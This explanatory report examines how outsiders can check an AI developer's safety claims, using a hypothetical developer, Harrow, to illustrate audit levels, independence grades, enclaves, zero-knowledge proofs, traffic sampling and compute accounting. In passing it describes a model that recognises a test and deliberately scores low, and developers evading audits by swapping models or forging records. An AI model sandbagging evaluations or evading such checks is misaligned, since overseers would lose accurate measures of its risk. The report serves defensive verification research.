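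None of this meets AAL-3, which requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor, and that an oversight body receive the unredacted reports and be able to inspect the audit itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would pay its licensed verifier, so the verifier would not meet the conditions for AAL-3 even if it had full access to the developer.

### Three grades of independence

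Ghanem and Al-Bander designed their scheme for audits of AI agents, such as one that matches a company's invoices to its orders, so applying it to a developer's safety report extends its purpose. They argue that auditors usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money, which misses two other ways an audit can go wrong. The auditor may use the same technology as the system it is checking, and somebody may have forged the evidence. They therefore give each audit three grades, each from 0 to 3.

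| Grade | Who controls the auditor (P) | What technology the two sides share (S) | Who could have forged the evidence (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model and version, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the system, which wrote the account itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different version of the model, with shared tools, filters or hosting | The company that runs the system or keeps its logs, but not the system |
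| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools; at most the same cloud | The provider, but only by inventing a record before filing it |
| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI; a separate route to the data; openly documented technology on both sides | Only someone who has broken the protected chip or its signing system |

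The letters stand for principal, substrate and evidence. Each higher grade of evidence blocks a kind of tampering that was possible at the grade below. Grade 2 requires signed records in a tamper-evident log with outside witnesses. Grade 3 also requires either attestation (a signed statement from a protected chip identifying the program that produced the record) or a comparable mathematical check.

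Readers have to interpret the evidence scale differently when the suspect is a developer. Grade 1 evidence protects against an AI agent that edits its own logs, but Harrow itself keeps the logs. If Harrow is dishonest, its logs are only slightly better evidence than its own claims.

On the substrate scale, a company that won't disclose what technology it uses can score at most 1, because "unknown is not independent". A person who repeats a check by hand shares no AI with the system, so that check can score a 3. It scores lower if the person has to read the data through the audited company's software, which might cut off or hide part of it.

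To assign the grades, the auditor first lists the AI systems on both sides and works out who pays, hosts and instructs whom. It then compares the technology on each side, grades every record the opinion will rely on, and tests how the system behaves. The audit gets the same evidence grade as the worst record it relies on. A named person, never an AI system, signs the opinion and must have the authority to withhold it.

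### Why the lowest grade counts

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three:

grade = min(P, S, E)

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue for this rule on the grounds that someone who wants to cheat needs only one weakness to exploit. Good evidence doesn't stop an auditor under the company's control from approving a false report. An honest auditor who relies on the same AI as the audited system will tend to miss what that system missed, and forged records can mislead even the best auditor. A high grade on one scale doesn't make up for a low one on another, and averaging the grades would hide the weakness.

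One example is a purchasing agent that checks invoices. The company's internal audit team sets up a second agent to repeat the checks, using the same model family and the provider's ordinary logs. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, and the audit gets the lowest, 0, the same as if the first agent had certified its own work. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note that fooled the first agent would probably fool the second too. If an outside firm instead uses another vendor's model, a simple rule-based program and attested records, the grades are 2, 3 and 3, and the audit gets 2.

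They also tested the lowest-grade rule in a mathematical model. For each of the 64 possible combinations of the three grades, they calculated how likely the audit was to catch and report a fault, using the worst result across four kinds of fault. The rule gave an audit too much credit in 26.6 per cent of the combinations and too little in 23.4 per cent. Multiplying the three grades gave too much credit in 15.6 per cent and too little in 34.4 per cent, while a simple average gave too much in 92.2 per cent. These results depend on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, which nobody has yet measured in real audits.

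There is therefore a strong case against averaging, but a weaker one for choosing the minimum over every other cautious rule. Using the minimum also assumes that a 2 on one scale is roughly equivalent to a 2 on another, which Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge they haven't shown. In their model, an internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 has a 51.6 per cent chance of catching and reporting the worst-case fault. An outside firm with a 2 on every scale has a 45.8 per cent chance, yet it gets the higher overall grade. Because of cases like this, they require auditors to publish all three grades and treat the overall grade as a summary.

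The outside firm's 45.8 per cent also covers only four kinds of fault, and none of them is inventing a record before filing it, which matters a great deal for safety reports. When Ghanem and Al-Bander add that as a fifth kind, every audit with an evidence grade of 2 or below drops to zero in the worst case.

### Harrow's report, graded

Suppose Harrow pays an outside firm to spend three months auditing its safety report. The firm interviews staff, reads samples of the logs and repeats part of the intrusion test. It also compares the released model's answers with those of the tested model. Harrow has filed its test results and a commitment to the model's weights in a witnessed log.

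This is roughly an AAL-2 audit. Brundage and colleagues assign levels to audits, not to individual claims, so the sensible way to grade a claim is to ask whether an AAL-2 audit could have found it false.

AAL-2 includes checking claim (a), that the released model is the tested model. This check would probably expose an accidental mix-up, but it might not expose Harrow if it recognised the auditor's account and sent the auditor's questions to a different model.

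It could do so for claim (b), the score of 31 per cent, too, if the firm repeats the test often enough. If Harrow-3 averages 46, with a standard deviation of 12 points, one new run that scores 46 would prove little, since a run of 31 is not unusual. The average of four new runs has a standard error of 12/√4 = 6 points. If that average were 46, Harrow's 31 would be 2.5 standard errors below it, and the firm would have good reason to ask how Harrow chose its figure.

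The AAL-2 audit doesn't support claim (c), that Harrow trained no other large model, because an audit at that level can't detect an undisclosed training run. For that claim, the firm can rely only on Harrow's own statement.

The independence grades take four steps:

1. Harrow hired and pays the firm, so P is 2 for all three claims.
2. S depends on how the firm made each check. For (a), it used its own short program to compute the hash of the weights, but had to read them from Harrow's storage, so 2 is a fair grade. For (b), Harrow would not let the long test transcripts leave the building, and the firm had Harrow-3 read and score them, including those from its own runs. That makes S 0. For (c), people read the records of chip use through Harrow's software, which is a shared tool, so S is 1.
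3. E is the grade of the worst record behind each opinion. For (a), the commitment earns a 2, but only Harrow's own deployment log shows which file is serving customers, and that earns a 1. For (b), the results are in the witnessed log, so E is 2. For (c), the records of chip use earn a 1, but they cover only the data centres on a list that Harrow wrote. The list is Harrow's own account, so E is 0.
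4. The lowest of the three is the grade.

| Claim | Support from an AAL-2 audit | P | S | E | Independence grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Released model is the tested model | Yes, barring deliberate deception | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (b) Scored 31 per cent | Yes, barring deliberate deception | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (c) Trained no other large model | None | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two schemes differ most on the score. The firm closely examined the intrusion test, which counts for a lot under the AALs, but let the audited model mark its own work. If the firm had the work marked by another vendor's model on the firm's own machines, S and the overall grade would both rise to 2. Harrow could still have invented the results before filing them, and only attested test runs would rule that out. Even with attested runs, the overall grade would stay at 2 as long as Harrow paid the auditor.

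Claim (a) would also rise to level 2 if a protected chip attested which file was serving customers. Claim (c) is harder to raise because the evidence depends on Harrow's list of chips being complete. Even if Harrow produced perfect, attested records for every chip on the list, the claim would be false if it had rented unlisted chips somewhere else.

The same arithmetic applies to METR's autumn work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, which is better than grade 2 requires, but METR's access depended on Anthropic's agreement, so the work doesn't reach grade 3. The evidence was largely Anthropic's internal data, which suggests a 1. Anthropic also supplied free tokens, the units companies use to meter model use, and METR used most of them for data analysis, so Anthropic's models presumably analysed Anthropic's data. If METR rested a conclusion on such an analysis and nobody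 repeated it by other means, S would be 0, and so would the grade for that conclusion.

### A high level for the wrong question

An audit can meet the highest level of proof without giving readers the information they need. Suppose the Network Intrusion Test uses only old software that hardly anyone still runs. Even if a regulator appointed the auditor and a protected chip attested every run, the score would be weak evidence of whether Harrow-3 could break into a modern bank's network.

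Ghanem and Al-Bander call this "well-attested irrelevance". They reply that they grade only independence, so choosing the right questions remains the auditor's job. But they require auditors to state which list of threats they tested against, so that readers can look for gaps.

Brundage and colleagues try to design their levels to prevent what they call abstraction errors, where an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. For example, the public model may be well controlled while a riskier one runs internally. A company may change a filter or add a tool after the test, or combine parts that are safe separately into something that isn't. It may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed to thieves. At higher levels, auditors examine more of the company, which rules out more of these errors. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors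 to set their own measures and widen an audit when they find something unexpected.

That helps when somebody knows how to measure the danger. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies seldom make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass such tests. Levels of proof suit narrow claims like Harrow's three much better than a claim that a model's overall risk is low. For the broader claim, a high level mostly means that the auditors saw a lot of evidence before making a judgement.

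### Levels as badges

A level is short enough to use in advertisements, where it could mislead. Harrow could have its most harmless model audited and then call itself "an AAL-2 company", or keep using the label after changing the model.

To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, its level, the auditor's reservations, and what the auditor left out and why. They also want a certificate to lapse or drop to a lower level when something important changes, since a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. But they concede that nobody yet agrees on how big a change should trigger a new review. If the threshold is too low, Harrow's certificate would lapse with every minor update, but if it's too high, the certificate could stay valid after the audited model has been replaced.

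Companies can also grade themselves. A firm that sells verification services applied Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme to its own records and gave itself a 2 for both control and evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a grade that a company gives itself as a claim at P=0 about P=2, and the self-assessment's author acknowledged this problem.

The label "independently audited" can also mean less if the audit was done at a low level. The White House accord doesn't specify what access auditors should have, so a company could keep its promise with an AAL-1 audit, and a reader who saw only the label couldn't tell which level was used.

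### The price in access

Each higher level of proof gives outsiders more of a company's secrets, such as training methods, which could be stolen from an auditor's laptop. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. They propose that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors see different parts of the business. The most sensitive tests would run in a sealed environment that protects the company's model from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on protected chips, but only with small systems that no customer uses.

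Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. They don't recommend the highest level in every case, partly because costs rise steeply. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might be defined as those whose models have been within three months of the best in the past year. Higher levels make sense where a mistake would be worse or where companies have strong reasons to cut corners.

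Deeper access can also leave the public with less to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can learn from the list what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

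## Can a developer prove a claim without handing over its model?

When an outsider tests a secret model, one side normally has to take a risk. If Harrow gives the auditor its weights, a thief could steal them from the auditor. If the auditor sends its questions to Harrow instead, they may end up in the training data for Harrow's next model, even by accident, which would make that model's score much less meaningful. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined.

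Four techniques let a developer prove something about a model without handing it over. The developer can run the test inside a protected chip, prove the result mathematically, let someone re-run parts of the training, or let someone record the traffic in its data centre and recompute random samples. Each technique still requires people to trust something, such as a chip maker or the guards at a building, but they no longer depend on the developer's word alone.

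### Testing inside a protected chip

Some chips can set aside an enclave, an area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret, which the chip uses to sign an attestation, a statement that identifies each piece of software loaded in the enclave by its hash. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's published certificates, then compare the hashes with those of the software they expected.

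Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to use enclaves for safety tests. For Harrow it would work like this:

1. An enclave starts up and produces an attestation. Harrow and the auditor each check it before sending anything.
2. Harrow sends its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends its encrypted questions and scoring program.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score.
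4. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program. The statement goes into a public log.
5. To serve customers, Harrow loads its model into another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the log.

This proves that a model got a particular score on a particular set of questions, and that customers are now using that same model.

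Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's servers with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights. Their enclave couldn't use a graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. The model produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 202 on a graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of that 48-fold difference came from using a slower chip, while the enclave roughly doubled the cost. They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, which partly explains why it scored 51 per cent on a general-knowledge test, against 59 per cent for the uncompressed model. A similar drop on a safety test could make a model look less dangerous than it is.

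Newer graphics processors have enclaves of their own. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried one in 2024 with Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that neither side put a real secret into it. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what the enclave would run.

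The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026, when Google DeepMind let two outside bodies test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. AVERI, Brundage's research institute, used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute tested for content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes protecting real assets as the central milestone that the 2024 trial had not reached.

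An enclave protects the auditor's questions only if the software inside it doesn't send them out, but Harrow may not want to show the auditor its software. OpenMined addresses this by letting each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

Google's pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini to use only open functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that some of Google's code would go into the enclave uninspected. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation. The pilot was a good safeguard against accidental leaks, but an auditor who suspected Google of cheating would still have needed to trust Google for part of the evidence. Every user of an enclave also has to trust the chip maker, because outsiders can't inspect the lowest layers of its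 software.

The slowdown is now under 5 per cent, according to Trask and colleagues, who cite Nvidia, the chip's maker. Model size is a bigger obstacle. The pilot ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 80 billion weights at one byte each. If Harrow-3 has several hundred billion weights, it needs several chips with protected links between them. Trask and colleagues plan this as their next step. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

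### Proving the result mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets Harrow show that it did a computation correctly without revealing anything else about its secret inputs. The proof is a file that anyone can check with a short program. If Harrow used weights other than those it committed to, or changed the result, the check would almost certainly fail.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applied this to whole audits. The developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider then asks a question, such as whether the data contains a certain copyrighted work, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof. An audit could cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier, both tiny by today's standards. The method revealed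 the model's architecture, and it could not detect whether someone had tampered with the training data beforehand.

Proving every step of training is expensive, so Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove only how the finished model performs:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the model's architecture and how to score it.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the questions.
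4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the score.

Harrow can't tune the model to the questions, because the weights are fixed before it sees them. But it does eventually see them, so the auditor has to write new questions for every audit. An enclave could keep the same questions secret for years.

Liang and colleagues report that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it takes less than half a second. These times are for a text of 512 tokens. They measured each operation separately on made-up inputs and added up the results, and did not prove a real test from start to finish. The proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the one Harrow serves.

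Work on larger models has started. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework for DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights. The proof stays the same size however large the model is, which saves the auditor work, but Harrow would care more about how long the proof takes to make.

Estimates of that time vary enormously. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) quotes about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, assuming a separate proof for every token at 803 seconds each. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) starts from the same measurement but estimates about 13 minutes, because a finished answer of that length can go through the model in a single pass and so needs only one proof. Cankaya's paper is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute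 (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

Harrow's intrusion test would take longer. A transcript of 200,000 tokens is about 100 times the length of this passage, so it would take roughly 22 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya assumes that a model 100 times as large takes ten times as long, so each run would take nine days. Harrow could spread the work over many processors. These times are extrapolated and probably optimistic, since processing a long text takes more computation than processing its parts separately.

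A zero-knowledge proof requires less trust than the other techniques, because people have to trust only the cryptography and the software that implements it, not a chip maker or a guard. But the proof covers only the computation. In an intrusion test, for example, the model attacks a simulated network. The proof takes the network's responses as given, so it can't show that the network was set up fairly.

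### Re-running parts of the training

A proven score doesn't show how training produced it. Harrow might have trained Harrow-3 to do badly on the intrusion test, and an auditor needs a record of the training to find that out.

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes checking a transcript of that process, which contains the settings, the order of the data and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Re-running everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the auditor re-runs only selected segments. For each one, the auditor starts from a saved copy, trains on the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy, allowing for small differences between machines.

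This works better against widespread falsification than against a single false entry. Suppose the transcript has 1,000 segments and the auditor re-runs ten at random, using 1 per cent of the computation that the training took. If Harrow falsified 100 segments, the auditor has about a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If Harrow falsified only one, the chance is 1 per cent, and that one segment might be enough to teach a model to fail a test.

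*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi et al., 2023) therefore combines re-running with checks that take little enough compute to use on every segment. For example, an auditor can look for odd jumps in the model's error rate or in how far its weights moved. The auditor can also test whether each saved copy shows memorization of the data it was supposedly just trained on.

Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor receives the full transcript, including the weights and the data, which Harrow wants to avoid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing the re-runs in a data centre that both sides trust. It also suggests having individual chips save snapshots of their part of the weights, which would make the transcript harder to forge, and estimates that this is one to five years away.

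A zero-knowledge proof of the training would remove the need for a trusted data centre, but it is still far too slow. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, the Kaizen system took 882 seconds to prove one training step for a model with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes such work as prototypes that have yet to scale beyond toy examples.

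### Recording traffic and recomputing a sample

Cankaya designed his system for an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, neither of which would trust a chip the other had made. It records what passes in and out of a data centre and checks random pieces of it later:

1. Inspectors fit taps to the cables that connect groups of AI chips to the outside. Each tap computes hashes of the passing traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
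2. The developer keeps the traffic itself, with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
3. The inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
4. The developer supplies the matching traffic to a sealed room inside its own data centre. If anything is missing or doesn't match its hash, the developer has failed the check.
5. Computers in the room repeat the job and compare the result with the recorded one.
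6. Only the verdict leaves the room.

The room would hold at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and no verdict would leave the room unless all the sets produced the same one. The parts that both sides have to trust, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light, are simple enough to inspect. The system also depends on guards, cameras and searches to stop anyone from bypassing the taps.

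Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The design is a working draft, which he published partly so that experts could find its mistakes, and several important parts do not exist yet. An oversight body in one country could probably use a simpler version, since Harrow and its auditor might both trust a chip that the American and Chinese governments would not.

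#### How many records to check

Random checks can find frequent cheating cheaply. If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of the records are false and the inspectors check 300, the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. The inspectors therefore have a 95.1 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so 300 checks are as informative for a billion records as for 100,000. The table gives Cankaya's figures for larger and smaller samples.

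| Records checked | Chance of catching it if 1% are false | Chance of catching it if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula assumes that the developer can't predict which records the inspectors will pick and that a check always detects a false record. If checks detect only half of the false records sampled, 300 checks find a problem 78 per cent of the time instead of 95. Sampling is very unlikely to find a single false record among a billion. The auditor should check all six of Harrow's intrusion tests rather than sample them.

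Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical, because the developer has to prove only the sampled jobs. Cankaya imagines a developer with 200,000 graphics processors serving a model with 13 billion weights. If it set aside 100 of them to make proofs, it could prove about 11,000 answers a day. If no proof failed that day, there would be 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.028 per cent of the answers broke the rules. A model 100 times as large would need about 1,000 processors for the same result, if the computing needed grows as he assumes.

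#### Why a repeated computation can differ

Recomputing a job may not reproduce the original output, because the same model can give different answers to the same question even with its deliberate randomness turned off. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if the machine adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Busy AI servers constantly change the order of their sums. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers.

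If an auditor tolerates small differences, a dishonest developer might hide something within them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an auditor can often reproduce the rounding exactly. The developer has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. The auditor doesn't need the same type of chip, because software can imitate it. The rounding errors are then evidence of which model and set-up the developer used, since a different model or set-up would have left different errors. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, using software that is not yet efficient.

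Even exact recomputation can't show why a result fails to match. Harrow might have lied about what the job was, or a cosmic ray might have flipped a bit in a chip. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how they will investigate a mismatch, so that neither a cheating developer can blame every mismatch on a fault nor an inspector assume that every mismatch is cheating.

### Choosing a technique

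| Technique | What it proves | What people must still trust | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected chip | This model got this score on these questions | The chip maker, and any code that nobody inspected | Under 5 per cent on recent chips | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, for a rounded copy of the model | The cryptography and its software | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, added up from parts | 13 billion weights with measured times; one framework for 671 billion |
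| Re-running training | These data and settings produced these weights | The place where the re-run happens | In proportion to the share re-run | 10.1 million weights in the zero-knowledge version |
| Recorded traffic | The sampled jobs were what the developer said | Guards, cables and taps | Target of under 10 per cent of the hardware's price | No complete system; exact recomputation at 4 billion weights |

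*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) compares several of these approaches. It concludes that zero-knowledge proofs suit occasional audits where people want to rely on cryptography alone, enclaves suit cases where people trust the hardware, and sampling suits a constant stream of jobs. For a safety report that comes out a few times a year, either zero-knowledge proofs or enclaves could work, but enclaves are much closer to handling a model of Harrow-3's size.

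### Is Harrow serving the model it tested?

If Harrow served its model from enclaves, customers could check claim (a), that the released model is the tested one, with every answer. Microsoft already offers such a service, with a public policy that names the approved model, software and standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Anthropic has published a design for a similar one.

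Compressing Harrow's model changes its hash, so Schnabl and colleagues would do the compression inside an enclave too and have the chip sign a statement linking the old hash to the new one. Customers would then know which model the compressed one came from, but not whether it was as safe as the original.

An auditor can also use a model's answers to check its identity. AI models choose each token partly at random. In a test by Karvonen and colleagues, the company and the auditor start from the same random seed, so both should get the same tokens, and more than 98 per cent match. If the company secretly uses a heavily compressed model, the mismatches grow, and the test can almost always detect the switch within 300 tokens. The researchers tried it on models with up to 30 billion weights.

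A company that is cheating may not cooperate over random seeds, so other tests use only the text of the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares a service's answers with many answers from a trusted copy of the same model. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest companies use different settings, which tend to make all the answers more surprising or all of them less surprising. The test corrects for that shift and counts the answers that still look odd.

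TokenRhythm tested its method on 26 honest services and 16 combinations of model, settings and substitute. With 200 questions, costing less than $0.16 in fees, the method wrongly flagged an honest service at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When one answer in ten came from a different model, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations. TokenRhythm also reports that Zhu and colleagues' test never detected substitution in the main comparisons, though TokenRhythm used its own adaptation of that test and its team had an interest in the result.

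In one combination, *API-TAIL* also never detected the switch, even with 400 questions. The substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its own developer. An auditor of Harrow should probably worry most about this kind of switch, because Harrow is more likely to serve a slightly different Harrow-3 than another developer's model. Repeating the test would not help here, because repetition only makes up for misses due to chance.

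These identity tests also need a trusted copy of the claimed model. A copy is easy to get when anyone can download the model, but the auditor would have to run its copy of Harrow-3 on Harrow's premises or inside an enclave. A mismatch wouldn't prove falsification either, since a bug could also cause one. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens and caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in some English conversations. It went undetected for weeks, and routine identity tests might have caught it sooner.

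### Did Harrow-3 really score 31 per cent?

For claim (b), the auditor could write new intrusion tasks after Harrow has committed to its weights, start six runs in an enclave and receive six signed results. Harrow could then neither invent a result nor report one run and leave out the other five.

An intrusion test would be harder to run in an enclave than the written prompts used in Google's pilots, because the model attacks a network of simulated computers, perhaps for hours. Those computers would also have to run inside the enclave, or the attestation would cover the model but not the network it attacked.

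Until someone builds that, the auditor could feed Harrow's saved transcripts back through the committed model, on Harrow's premises, and check whether Harrow-3 would have produced those tokens. This would expose an invented transcript or one from a weaker model. It wouldn't reveal a run that Harrow had deleted, so the auditor would still need the log of test runs.

### Relying on one technique

Researchers have defeated some proof-of-training schemes and some protected chips. If all of Harrow's evidence came from one make of chip, discovering one flaw could cast doubt on years of attestations. An attestation includes the version of the chip's internal software, so auditors can reject versions with known flaws, but that doesn't help with a flaw that only an attacker knows about.

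Using two techniques together is safer if they fail for different reasons. If each missed a false score 5 per cent of the time, and their failures were independent, both would miss it in only one case in 400. Two enclaves from the same manufacturer could share a flaw, so the second would add much less protection. An enclave and a later recomputation of the transcripts are less likely to share a flaw, although both would mislead if Harrow had committed to the wrong model.

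Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so people can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one of those chips could then expose both the weights and the questions, so Harrow has a reason to want fewer enclaves than a sceptical auditor would. Recomputing a sample later in a sealed room on Harrow's premises avoids some of this conflict, because no further copy of the model has to leave the building. Cankaya adds that inspectors can recheck old records with better software, so a cheat would have to fool future checks as well as present ones.

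### What a proven score leaves open

Even if Harrow uses all of this and nobody doubts that the released model scored 31 per cent, the certificate covers only the questions, tools and time limits in the test. Liang and colleagues caution that a certificate like theirs is not "a broader guarantee about a model's safety". If Harrow gave the model ten minutes to break into a network and a real attacker would give it ten days, the proof would be valid but the score would be a poor measure of the danger.

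Many AI tests have this weakness even when developers run them honestly. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that commonly used benchmarks have validity problems, meaning they may not measure what people think they measure.

Harrow-3 could also recognise the test and deliberately do badly. An enclave would sign the 31 per cent result whether or not this had happened. To find out, people have to read the transcripts and try to get the model to score higher.

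## How can inspectors find what a report leaves out?

Harrow's claim (c) is that it trained no large model other than Harrow-3 between 1 January and 30 June. Proofs about Harrow-3 can't confirm this, because every hash, attestation and repeated test of Harrow-3 would still be correct if Harrow had secretly trained a second model. To rule that out, an auditor would have to look everywhere Harrow could have trained one, including places Harrow never mentioned.

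Inspectors can't search everything, but a large hidden project uses chips, electricity, money and staff. Harrow would have to conceal all of these or give a false explanation for their use, so inspectors look for evidence that contradicts its account.

### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, also once missed what a country had left out of its reports. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, counted the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found it all there. Their findings were correct but covered only the declared material. Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. That programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers and a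 defector described some of the equipment.

By 1997, the IAEA had the power to ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never used that power to look for a secret programme. That year its board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can choose to sign. A state that signs must declare much more, including its uranium mines, its production of centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and can wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material.

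For a state with only the older kind of agreement, the IAEA concludes each year that *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the state has also accepted the protocol and the IAEA has found no sign of hidden activity, the agency can conclude that *all* nuclear material did. An auditor could likewise state whether an opinion covers all of Harrow's models or only those Harrow declared.

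Inspectors can also detect a false declaration by checking it against physical evidence. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's samples contained material of several ages, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once.

Nuclear inspectors can swab surfaces for radioactive dust left by past activity, but computing leaves no such residue. AI inspectors can instead use compute accounting, which relies on the fact that advanced chips are expensive, come from only a few companies, and use a lot of power.

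### Counting chip-hours

Compute accounting means tracking what a developer's chips were used for, to find training or use that the developer did not report. The auditor works out how many chip-hours Harrow had, subtracts the ones Harrow can explain, and asks about the rest.

Suppose Harrow has 100,000 chips. The six months from 1 January to 30 June contain 181 days, or 4,344 hours.

| Harrow's chips, 1 January to 30 June | Million chip-hours |
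|---|---|
| Available (100,000 × 4,344) | 434.4 |
| Training Harrow-3 | 181.2 |
| Answering customers | 130.0 |
| Experiments and tests | 70.0 |
| Repairs and idle time | 38.8 |
| Unexplained | 14.4 |

The unexplained 14.4 million chip-hours would be enough to train a second large model, though a much smaller one than Harrow-3. They could still pass for untidy bookkeeping, because they are only 3.3 per cent of the total. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they come to about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twice the level at which a developer has to notify the European Commission of a new model, and about a fifth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

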